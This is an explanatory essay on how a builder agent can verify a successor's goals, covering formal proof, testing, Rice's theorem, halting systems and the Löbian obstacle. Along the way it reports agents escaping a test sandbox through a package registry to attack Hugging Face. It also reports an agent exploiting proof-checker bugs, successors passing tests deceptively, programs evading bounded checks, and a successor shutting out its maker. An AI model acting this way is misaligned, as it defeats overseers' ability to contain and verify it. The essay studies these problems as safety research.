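# Verifying a Successor Agent's Goals Before Deployment: Formal Proof and Simulated Tests

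## The builder, the successor and the two ways of checking

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by how good it expects the results to be. It ranks outcomes by a rule called its goal function, or its utility function if the rule gives each outcome a number. Some agents can make other agents. A programmer can write a program that plays chess, and a sufficiently able program can write another program or a new version of itself. The agent that designs the new agent, checks it and decides whether to deploy it is called the builder, and the new agent is called the successor.

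A builder mostly wants a successor more capable than itself, since a less capable one would add little. It also wants the successor to serve its goals, and it has to establish this before deployment, because a more capable successor with different goals may be hard to stop afterwards. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this problem "robust delegation" and describes an odd balance of power, in which the builder has all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what to make, and the successor has it all in another, because it is far more intelligent.

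An agent that rewrites its own program is in the same position. Once a program edits its code and restarts, the new code makes the decisions and the old code cannot correct it, just as if the program had written a separate successor and shut itself down. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between keeping one's own goals steady over time and building a successor that shares them. The definition of trust in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes this link explicit. It divides an agent's life into moments, one for each decision, and one moment trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. The two moments need not belong to the same agent, so the definition also covers a human deciding whether to trust an AI system.

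The builder can try to prove mathematically that the successor will behave as intended, or it can run the successor in a simulated test and decide based on the result. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin) proposes that every self-modification should carry a proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement on a stated objective, because proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems that people evaluate through noisy observations. Many AI systems already rely on something closer to testing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an AI agent proposes a change to its own code or prompts, and an automated gate, such as a test suite, accepts or rejects it.

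### An example with two registers

A small invented example illustrates the builder's problem. A computer has two registers, storage cells that each hold one number, and both hold 0. The goal is to fill them with two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Success pays 20 dollars, leaving the registers untouched pays nothing, and any other result costs 1,000 dollars.

The answer is 2 and 6, which anyone who knows school algebra can find without building a successor. For the example to be useful, we have to assume a builder that can check a pair of numbers by adding and multiplying them but has no method for finding the right pair, so it writes a successor to find it.

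A successor that guesses, writing the right pair with probability *p* and a wrong one otherwise, earns 20*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average. That is positive only if *p* is above 1,000/1,020, or about 98.04 percent. Even if the successor is right 98 times in 100, the builder loses an average of 40 cents per run. So the builder wants a successor that either succeeds or touches nothing. A successor that never does anything would also qualify, so the builder has to show separately that its successor will ever succeed.

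### Why the builder judges by its present goals

Suppose the builder could deploy a successor whose goal function counts every result as a success worth 20 dollars. The successor might write 3 and 5, which have the right sum but the wrong product. It would count this as a success, but the builder would lose 1,000 dollars. The builder evaluates successors with the goal function it has when it chooses, and by that function this successor is a terrible investment.

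*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) generalised the point, arguing that almost all sufficiently capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though it discusses exceptions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the argument mathematically and looked for cases where it fails. In one of the paper's models, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The paper illustrates this with a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program send a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1.

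Whether the program sends the command depends on how it evaluates the future. If it uses whatever utility function it will have by then, no outcome scores higher than a permanent 1. If it uses its current function and predicts that the altered program will have no reason to win games, the command scores about the same as resigning. A program that used its current function but ignored how the change would affect its later moves would not count the command as harmful. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates them with its current utility function.

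That settles what a builder should want, but it is less help in recognising a good successor. The agents in these proofs choose optimally among all the modifications available to them, which assumes they can work out what each would lead to. A builder can't do that for a successor smarter than itself.

### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into the same difficulty in his fiction. When he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, opens with this anecdote and then turns to a better test case, the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

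Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves and do as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not predict its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations and how it scored positions, which gave them good reason to expect it to choose moves that led toward a win. They were more confident about the game's outcome than about the next move.

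A thought experiment in the same entry separates these two kinds of knowledge. An observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move but very different expectations about who will win. A surprising move by Deep Blue is bad for its opponent, since the program probably found something the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The belief that Deep Blue is trying to win therefore comes from knowing how the program selects its moves, not from summarizing beliefs about the individual moves.

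Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a builder cannot check what its successor would do in every scenario. If it could, the successor would be no smarter than the builder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who in 2013 studied agents that use proofs to decide whether to trust their successors, named this the Vingean principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses, where a person of ordinary intelligence can predict a flawless player.

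A reader of that entry objected that a person with enough paper could predict Deep Blue's every move by carrying out its computations by hand. That is true, so the principle concerns what a builder can foresee without working through the successor's thinking step by step. A builder with a fast computer can run those steps, which amounts to a simulated test. The builder then learns what the successor does in the situations the builder thought to simulate, but the successor will also meet others.

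The builder can still use Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about a more capable agent whose particular actions one cannot predict. People reason this way about their own future selves. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a traveller plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city and works out the individual steps on the day. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned this way about their machine when they formed what Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes as a "well-justified but abstract belief" about it.

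In a formal setting, the successor's actions may then appear only in general statements. For the registers, the statement would be that for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* either succeeds or leaves the registers untouched. Suppose the successor consists of a search routine, however clever or opaque, and a final step that writes the two numbers it finds to the registers only if their sum is 8 and their product is 12. The builder can prove the general statement from the final step alone, without knowing which numbers the search will produce. It must also make sure that the search routine can't write to the registers itself or tamper with the final step.

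Standard decision theory has no good way to represent a belief of this kind, because it assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, for such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which optimal policy it will follow. Proofs handle such beliefs better, since one can prove a general statement without working out its instances. Benya Fallenstein and Soares made this case in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, they thought it unlikely that real agents would ever act on proofs alone, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

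### Theories, proofs and soundness

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover 0, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction. Induction is the principle that if a statement is true of 0, and whenever it is true of a number it is also true of the next, then it is true of every whole number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A short program can check a proof mechanically, even if finding the proof was extremely hard, so proofs suit a builder that is less clever than its successor.

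A program is a string of symbols, and a number can encode that string. The claim "This program never writes a wrong pair" can therefore be written in Peano arithmetic as a sentence about whole numbers, which someone may manage to prove.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory would certify every successor, including ruinous ones. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but some consistent theories are unsound. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction". Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, this axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is still consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a successor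 searches all the proofs of Peano arithmetic for a contradiction and fills in the registers once it finds one. The enlarged theory proves that this search will end, although it never does.

How much this matters depends on the guarantee. If a successor writes a wrong pair, it does so after finitely many steps, so any theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove that it happened by retracing those steps. If the theory also proved "this successor never writes a wrong pair", it would contradict itself. A consistent theory is therefore enough for guarantees that something never happens. A guarantee that the successor will eventually succeed needs more than consistency, and soundness would be enough. But a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own soundness. This limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, is a problem when the successor reasons as the builder does.

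### What each check covers

In the simplest version of the register example, testing is clearly the better method. If the successor is a program without inputs or randomness, it does the same thing every time, so one completed run on an exact copy of the machine shows what it will do. But suppose the program reads the computer's clock and writes 2 and 6 on every day except one, when it writes 3 and 5. A test on any other day will show the correct output. A proof that the program always writes 2 and 6 has to cover every date, and the builder will not find one in a sound theory because the statement is false.

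A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, however many there are, but no others. Suppose the builder wrongly assumes that no other program can write to the registers. The proof is still valid, but the 1,000 dollars are lost. A test on the actual machine might have caught the fault in a minute.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a real case that should worry advocates of both formal proof and testing. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A proof about an idealised circuit would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to include a radio in the model. A bench test would have detected the oscillation without revealing that it might stop in a room without computers.

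Soares and Fallenstein mainly argue against relying on tests alone. When a mistake could be catastrophic, they argue, even extensive tests are not enough without a formal understanding of why the system should go on working outside them. A capable successor poses a problem that the oscillator did not, because it might notice the test and behave well only to get deployed (deceptive alignment). Soares and Fallenstein also acknowledge that proof is hard at this level. Existing verification methods could show that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would be much harder to verify, since much of its value lies in strategies that nobody anticipated. The builder may also be unable to write down what the general is supposed to achieve. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent, human or artificial, may not understand its own goals well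 enough to state them exactly.

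## What a proof must state, and why no method works for every program

A proof about a successor is about mathematical objects, so someone must first express the machine, its surroundings and the builder's wishes as formulas. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs or counterexamples, takes a model *S* of the system, here the successor, a model *E* of the environment it will act in, and a property Φ, which is the specification. The verifier answers yes if *S* has the property Φ in *E*. If it answers no, it usually supplies a run in which *S* violates Φ, and some verifiers supply a proof with a yes.

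The builder still has to judge whether these formulas match the real machine, the real world and the real goal. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make this dependence explicit by defining a guarantee as the system satisfying its specification "with respect to the world model". They ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

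### How a true proof can mislead

In the register example, the successor could search by any method and then write its two numbers only if their sum is 8 and their product is 12. The proof that it never writes a wrong pair takes a few lines, but a mistake in any of the three inputs can make the proof worthless.

Suppose each register holds 8 bits, so arithmetic wraps around at 256 and adding 1 to 255 gives 0. The numbers 66 and 198 add up to 264, which the machine records as 8. Their product is 13,068, which it records as 12. The pair passes the final check, the successor writes it, and the builder loses 1,000 dollars. The proof is correct for ordinary whole-number arithmetic, but it does not apply to arithmetic that wraps around.

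The model of the environment can also be wrong without any visible sign. If the machine writes one register at a time, the registers briefly hold 2 and 0. A model that assumes the power never fails can omit that state, but in a building with bad wiring, a power failure may stop the successor there permanently.

Suppose the builder proves that whenever the successor stops, the registers hold either a correct pair or two zeros. A program that writes 3 and 5 and then loops forever meets this specification because it never stops.

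A more damaging mismatch occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated test environment. The agents escaped through the package registry, a component for downloading software, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that the tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, whereas agents could also make the deployed registry send requests to other servers. They argue that a proof that nothing could escape from the environment as modelled would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

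Kang and Kim add two more ways a valid-looking proof can fail. The theory may be inconsistent, or the program that checks the proof may have a bug. They consider the first risk more tolerable, since all proofs in a theory share the one assumption that it is consistent, and mathematicians have examined that assumption for a century. Checkers do have bugs, and in 2026 the maintainers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired several in its kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is accepted. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a falsehood in two separate ways. A builder that hopes to rely on a successor's own proofs therefore needs a correct checker, though Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that people need not understand the proof itself, only the specification and a checker of perhaps a few hundred lines.

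For systems that learn, all three inputs are hard to write down. Seshia and colleagues use a self-driving car as their example. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A model that allows the other cars to do almost anything produces so many false alarms that the verification is useless. The system is a neural network that may keep changing as it meets new data, so a proof about the current network may not cover later versions. Nobody knows how to write a specification for the part of the car that tells people from other objects. *Sciduction* (2012) reports that in industrial practice, even outside machine learning, specifications are rarely complete and sometimes contradict themselves.

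For this last problem, Seshia and colleagues sensibly suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car rather than that of the recogniser. "Keep at least this far from every object while moving" is a precise statement, and it does not mention neural networks. But "pursue my goals", which is what a builder would like to prove about a successor, is much less precise.

### Why copying the goal function is not enough

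If a builder's goal function is a piece of code, the builder can paste it into the successor without specifying what the code is for, but this can go badly wrong. Salib (2024) explains why in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, a paper on whether AI systems would have reason to improve themselves.

Salib imagines a machine whose function counts only the paper clips made by "this machine". It builds a more capable successor and gives it a copy of the function. In the copy, "this machine" refers to the successor, so only the successor's clips count. If there is steel for 1,000 clips and the successor takes all of it, the successor scores 1,000 by its own function and 0 by its maker's. It therefore does best by shutting its maker out, even though the two functions are identical as text.

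The builder can fix this in two ways. One is to rewrite the function so that it counts every clip, whoever makes it, so copies of the function always agree. The other is to have both machines maximise a single function, with the same code running in one place and returning one value that rises with each new clip. An agent that retrains itself under its old function is an example of the second, because there is only ever one function and one machine. Either fix removes the conflict over steel, which seems to solve the problem for a successor that actually maximises the function written into it.

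Salib objects that a trained system may not maximise its objective function. The function scores the system's behaviour during training, and the training process adjusts the network to raise those scores. The finished network need not represent the function at all. It may instead have learned another goal that happened to coincide with high scores, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI system earned rewards for opening chests and used up one key per chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the system earn rewards. Researchers then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys, though half of them were useless.

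A clip-making machine could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its training rewarded it for making clips, but it made them by bending metal and learned to pursue bending instead. It then trains a successor with the same objective function, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to pursue casting. The successor does better on the shared function but fails the first machine's actual goal, because it uses metal without bending it.

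The first machine cannot hand over its real goal either. Salib describes a learned goal as spread across billions of parameters. No separate component contains it, so the machine cannot find and copy it as it could the few lines of code in an objective function. The machine could reproduce the goal by copying all of its parameters, but a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" would again create a rival, because "I" would now refer to the copy. Salib expects learned goals to refer to the machine itself in this way, because a reward for clips made by anyone would teach the machine very little. This is less certain than he suggests. A machine that trains alone sees only clips that it made, so a goal of making clips and a goal of there being clips earn the same reward. By Salib's account of misgeneralisation, the network might have learned either.

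An exact copy is no more capable than the original, except that copies can be more numerous or run faster. A builder that wants a more capable successor, and uses a trained network, cannot identify the component that holds the goal and prove something about it, so it has to state its theorem about the successor's behaviour in response to each possible input.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no verifier can read any program and always decide correctly whether a given statement about its behaviour is true. This holds even for a verifier that only has to check one particular statement, unless that statement is true of every program or of none.

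Rice's theorem concerns programs that take a whole number as input and either return a whole number or run forever. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what, if anything, a program returns for each input. For example, "never returns 7" is semantic, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. An algorithm decides a property if, given any program, it correctly answers in finitely many steps whether the program has that property. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property.

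The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this in every case. If a program *H* did, it could be used to build a program *D* that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text as input. *D* then does the opposite, looping forever if the program halts and halting if it does not. When *D* is given its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

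To get from there to Rice's theorem, take any non-trivial semantic property and suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. Let *q* be a program that has the property. Given a program *M* and an input *w*, construct a new program *N* that, on any input, first runs *M* on *w* and ignores the result. If that run ends, *N* then does whatever *q* would do with *N*'s input. So if *M* halts on *w*, *N* behaves exactly like *q* and has the property, and if *M* never halts on *w*, *N* never returns anything and lacks it. An algorithm that could decide whether *N* has the property would also decide whether *M* halts on *w*, which no algorithm can do in general. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it and the answers swapped.

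*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which may run. One example uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. Adapted to the registers, the program goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, and if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it writes 3 and 5. Anyone can understand this program in a minute. It is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, and that is an open problem. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so no feasible test will show a fault in the program.

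Running a program can prove that it does something forbidden, but no run, however long, can prove that it never will. This asymmetry explains the title of Kang and Kim's paper. A Σ<sub>1</sub> statement claims that some case passes a mechanical check, so one example establishes it, whereas a Π<sub>1</sub> statement claims that every case passes and therefore needs a proof. Pérez-Acle shows that a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" is harder still to verify, because no method can confirm success for every program that fulfils the duty, or failure for every program that doesn't.

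He also constructs a safe program that a given gatekeeper cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and it does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program can never certify this one, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is hardly longer than the gatekeeper's code. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that programs like this are rare. That is only mildly reassuring to a builder, because a successor might have reasons to be hard to verify.

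### Systems that always halt

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion from this family of theorems. He argues that no system can be both general and open to lasting certification. The static part of his argument concerns a system that does not change. He shows that no verifier can be at once sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and tractable (it does so quickly).

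For unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita derives this result from Rice's theorem. For finite systems, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. He treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all configurations. An exhaustive check of one fixed configuration is possible in principle, but in the worst case it is probably far too slow.

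The finite part is a reply to Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept Rice's theorem and conclude that designers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems and build ones that always halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs. A verifier can run the network on each one and apply a judge function, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They suggest aiming for something like 2<sup>80</sup> inputs, which is optimistic, since checking them all would take about 38,000 years at a trillion checks per second.

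Halting alone is also not enough. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs some other program *M* for *n* steps, and returns 5 if *M* stopped at exactly the *n*th step and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it returns 5 for some input if and only if *M* halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs ever return 5. Melo and colleagues' check is possible because the inputs are limited in size as well. They recognise a related danger in agents, which call a network repeatedly in a loop that may never end, and they propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

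Even with such a limit, a verifier that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as running the program to the end. Pérez-Acle shows this by constructing a program, limited to *T* steps, that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. If the verifier finishes well before the limit, its prediction about this program is wrong.

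Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is to filter the network's outputs without examining the network itself. If the judge function rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead. The final check in the register example is a filter of this kind. It doesn't require a search through 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, and it works however opaque the network is. But the judge function must capture what the builder wants, and because it checks one output at a time, it can miss a harmful plan whose individual steps all look acceptable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system whose alignment can be decided may still be misaligned.

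Gumbau Mezquita answers that checking one finite machine doesn't help if the system may later rewrite itself into another configuration. But as long as the system stays on the same hardware, a rewritten program is only a different pattern in the same memory, so checking every state the memory can reach would cover all the rewrites. Such a check is far too slow for any real computer, and it fails if the system acquires more hardware. Neither problem comes from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, because the builder isn't asking about every finite machine.

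### Whether safety survives a rewrite

The part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument that bears most directly on successors is the dynamic one. Let φ<sub>*x*</sub> be the function that program number *x* computes, let *P* be the set of safe functions, and let Φ now stand for a rule that turns each program into its next version. He considers the set of programs whose status stays the same when the rule is applied once:

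$$\text{PRESERVE} = \{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\}$$

He proves that no algorithm can decide membership in this set if the rule meets three conditions. First, what the next version computes may depend only on what the present version computes. Second, a program that never returns anything must count as unsafe, and its next version must be unsafe too. Third, the rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

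From this he wrongly infers that no algorithm, given a program known to be safe now, can decide whether its next version will be safe. The "if and only if" also holds when both versions are unsafe, so the set is undecidable partly because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with, whereas his inference is only about programs already known to be safe. The inference fails in the paper's own example, where a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe under this rule, so an algorithm given a safe program can always answer correctly that its next version will be unsafe.

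The inference is true for some other rules, and one of them shows fairly well how much it proves. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with 0, 1 or 5, and the rule swaps the answers 0 and 1, changes 5 to 7 and leaves everything else alone. This rule meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. For each program *M*, there is a program that takes an input *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and returns 5 if *M* has halted and 0 otherwise. All of these programs are safe before the rewrite. Afterwards, each is safe exactly if its *M* never halts, so no algorithm can decide which ones stay safe.

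If the system instead starts with the program that always returns 0, its next version always returns 1, the one after that returns 0 again, and so on without end. It is still easy to prove that the system stays safe forever, because if every answer is 0 or 1 before a rewrite, every answer is 0 or 1 afterwards. This is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour eventually stops changing, since the rewrite rule is of the kind his theorem covers.

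He also claims that every practical check that is bounded and "faithful" can be evaded. He defines a bounded check as one that examines the system's behavior on a finite set of inputs and returns a verdict within a time limit. It is faithful if it approves whenever all the behavior it has seen is correct. A program can evade such a check by behaving correctly on the inputs in the set and incorrectly on all others. If the set changes from one version to the next, the program is changed to match, and the check approves every version although each is unsafe.

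This is correct, and it is a fair warning to anyone who relies on tests. It doesn't count against proofs, because the definition covers only checks that observe behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita writes as if every verifier had to work this way, because an algorithm can inspect only a finite amount. But a program's text is also finite, and it determines what the program does on every input. For example, someone can learn something about all pairs of numbers by reading the few lines of the register successor's final step.

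The same oversight weakens his argument against supervision. He reasons that a supervisor able to audit a general system must also be a general system, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a small, fixed program can check a proof. It may contain bugs, as Lean's kernel did, but it does not rewrite itself, and people can inspect it line by line.

### Programs written with a proof in mind

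All of these theorems are about a verifier that must handle every program it receives. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted in 2013 that a builder can still write a particular program so that a proof about it is possible. Kang and Kim likewise note that a particular program may still have a proof of safety even though no procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents another limit on universal verifiers and also recommends looking for evidence about individual cases.

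Kang and Kim also explain how a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs without following each one. The usual tool is an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. For the register successor, the invariant could be that either both registers hold 0 or the program is in its final step with a pair that has passed the check. This is true at the start. The search cannot make it false as long as the search cannot write to the registers or bypass the check to enter the final step. If the program finishes from a state where the invariant holds, the registers contain either two zeros or a correct pair.

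The proof does not restrict what happens inside the search. The search could be a universal computer, able to run any program, and it could keep rewriting its own code. It might well contain the Goldbach program as a subroutine. The guarantee would still hold, because no rewrite changes the final step. So Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion, that a system which can be permanently certified is no longer general, fails if "general" means able to compute anything computable and to keep improving. It holds only if "general" means free to adopt any rewrite at all, and then it is close to true by definition. He partly concedes this, granting that his theorem may not apply to a system that allows only a fixed set of changes, though such a system gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

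Some safe programs have no proof in a given theory, so a builder that insists on proof has to reject them along with the dangerous ones. In the terms of Gumbau Mezquita's static result, the builder keeps soundness and gives up completeness. Pérez-Acle regards this as reasonable for a gatekeeper, which needs a list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, but doesn't need a verdict on every program. A builder that needs one good successor can tolerate missing a thousand others. It is in a much worse position if it has to produce a proof for a finished neural network, because nobody designed that network to make an invariant easy to find. Kang and Kim therefore advise engineers to design a system around its proof from the beginning.

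None of the theorems shows whether successors worth building can be designed in this way. The register successor is an easy case because the builder can recognise a right answer. If the task were to run a company, the builder would have no short test for a good decision and would again face the problem of writing a specification.

The fixed final step also limits how far the successor can improve. The successor can replace its search any number of times, but it can never replace the check with a better or faster one. To allow such a replacement, the builder has to prove that the successor will adopt a new check only if it is at least as strict as the old one. The successor would naturally ensure this by proving it, and the builder's proof would then depend on whether what the successor proves is true.

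## Why a builder cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does

When a task has no quick check like the one in the register example, an obvious design is a successor that acts only on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a builder can approve such a successor if both reason in the same theory. The natural argument for approval has one gap, at the step that looks most trivial.

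### From "proved" to "true"

Suppose we replace the final step of the register successor. It can still search by any method, but it now looks for a pair of numbers together with a proof, in some theory *T*, that writing this pair reaches the goal. A proof checker lets the pair through to the registers only if the proof is valid. If the search finds nothing, both registers stay at 0 and the builder loses nothing. The same design would work for a task with no short test, though it is needlessly complicated for checking whether two numbers add up to 8.

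Let *b* be an action, here writing a particular pair of numbers, and let *G*(*b*) be the statement that *b* reaches the goal. For the registers, *G*(*b*) means that the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The symbol □ means "there is a proof in *T* that". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument, in slightly simplified notation, runs as follows.

The builder begins by reading the successor's code. The only instruction that writes to the registers comes after the proof checker, so whatever the successor does, there is a proof in *T* that it reaches the goal:

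$$\forall b:\ \mathrm{Does}(b) \rightarrow \Box G(b)$$

As with the numerical check, the builder can prove this in *T* from the final step alone. But the builder wants to know that whatever the successor does will in fact reach the goal:

$$\forall b:\ \mathrm{Does}(b) \rightarrow G(b)$$

To get there it needs one more statement, that if *T* proves an action reaches the goal, then the action does reach it:

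$$\forall b:\ \Box G(b) \rightarrow G(b)$$

This statement is a small part of the soundness of *T*, and anyone who uses *T* presumably believes it already. But the builder reasons only in *T*, so it has to prove the statement there.

If the successor hands over a proof that 2 and 6 are right, the builder can check it line by line and end up with the conclusion as a theorem of its own. But the builder cannot check proofs that the successor might find later. To approve all of them in advance, it would have to rule out a valid proof in *T* that 3 times 5 is 12, so even for the registers it would have to prove that *T* is consistent.

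The gap also appears when an agent weighs expected utilities. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a machine with a default action and a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. The component may suggest another action if it supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The machine checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid. For the registers, the default would be to do nothing.

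Engineers have a good argument for switching such a machine on, because it either takes the default or does something that *T* proves to be at least as good, and they believe what *T* proves. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the machine to use the same argument when it considers building another machine of the same design. It can repeat every part of the argument except the belief that what *T* proves is true.

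### Löb's theorem and its proof

The theorem that blocks the missing step began as an answer to a puzzle about self-reference. Kurt Gödel had studied sentences that assert their own unprovability. In a consistent theory such a sentence has no proof, so it is true. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that asserts its own provability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Martin Löb answered him three years later with a more general result. For any theory *T* that includes Peano arithmetic, and any sentence *P*:

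$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so *T* proves that if the sentence is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* therefore proves the sentence itself. The theorem is a problem for a builder because it means that *T* proves "if this is provable, then it is true" only for sentences that *T* also proves. Since its axioms are reasonable, one would expect *T* to prove this for many sentences it has not settled.

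The proof relies on three properties of provability:

- **Necessitation.** If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves □*A*. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and *T* can prove the result of any calculation that finishes.
- **Distribution.** *T* proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*). Given a proof of "if *A* then *B*" and a proof of *A*, one can write them one after the other and add *B* as the last line.
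- **Introspection.** *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*. This is necessitation again, except that *T* itself now proves that the rule works.

It also needs a peculiar sentence *L*, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *P*". Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves yields an *L* for which *T* proves

$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow P)$$

Every line below is a theorem of *T*, provided that *T* proves line 7.

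| Line | Formula | What it means and why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow P)$ | If *L* is true, then a proof of *L* would make *P* true. This is half of the equivalence that defines *L*. |
| 2 | $\Box(L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow P))$ | Line 1 is provable. This follows by necessitation. |
| 3 | $\Box L \rightarrow \Box(\Box L \rightarrow P)$ | A proof of *L* would give a proof of "if *L* is provable, then *P*". This is distribution applied to line 2. |
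| 4 | $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box P)$ | If *L* is provable, and provably so, then *P* is provable. This is distribution applied to line 3. |
| 5 | $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\Box L$ | If *L* is provable, then it is provably so. This is introspection. |
| 6 | $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$ | A proof of *L* would give a proof of *P*. Line 5 supplies the extra condition in line 4. |
| 7 | $\Box P \rightarrow P$ | If *P* is provable, then it is true. This is the assumption of the theorem. |
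| 8 | $\Box L \rightarrow P$ | A proof of *L* would make *P* true. This combines lines 6 and 7. |
| 9 | $L$ | Line 8 is the very thing that *L* is equivalent to, so *L* follows. |
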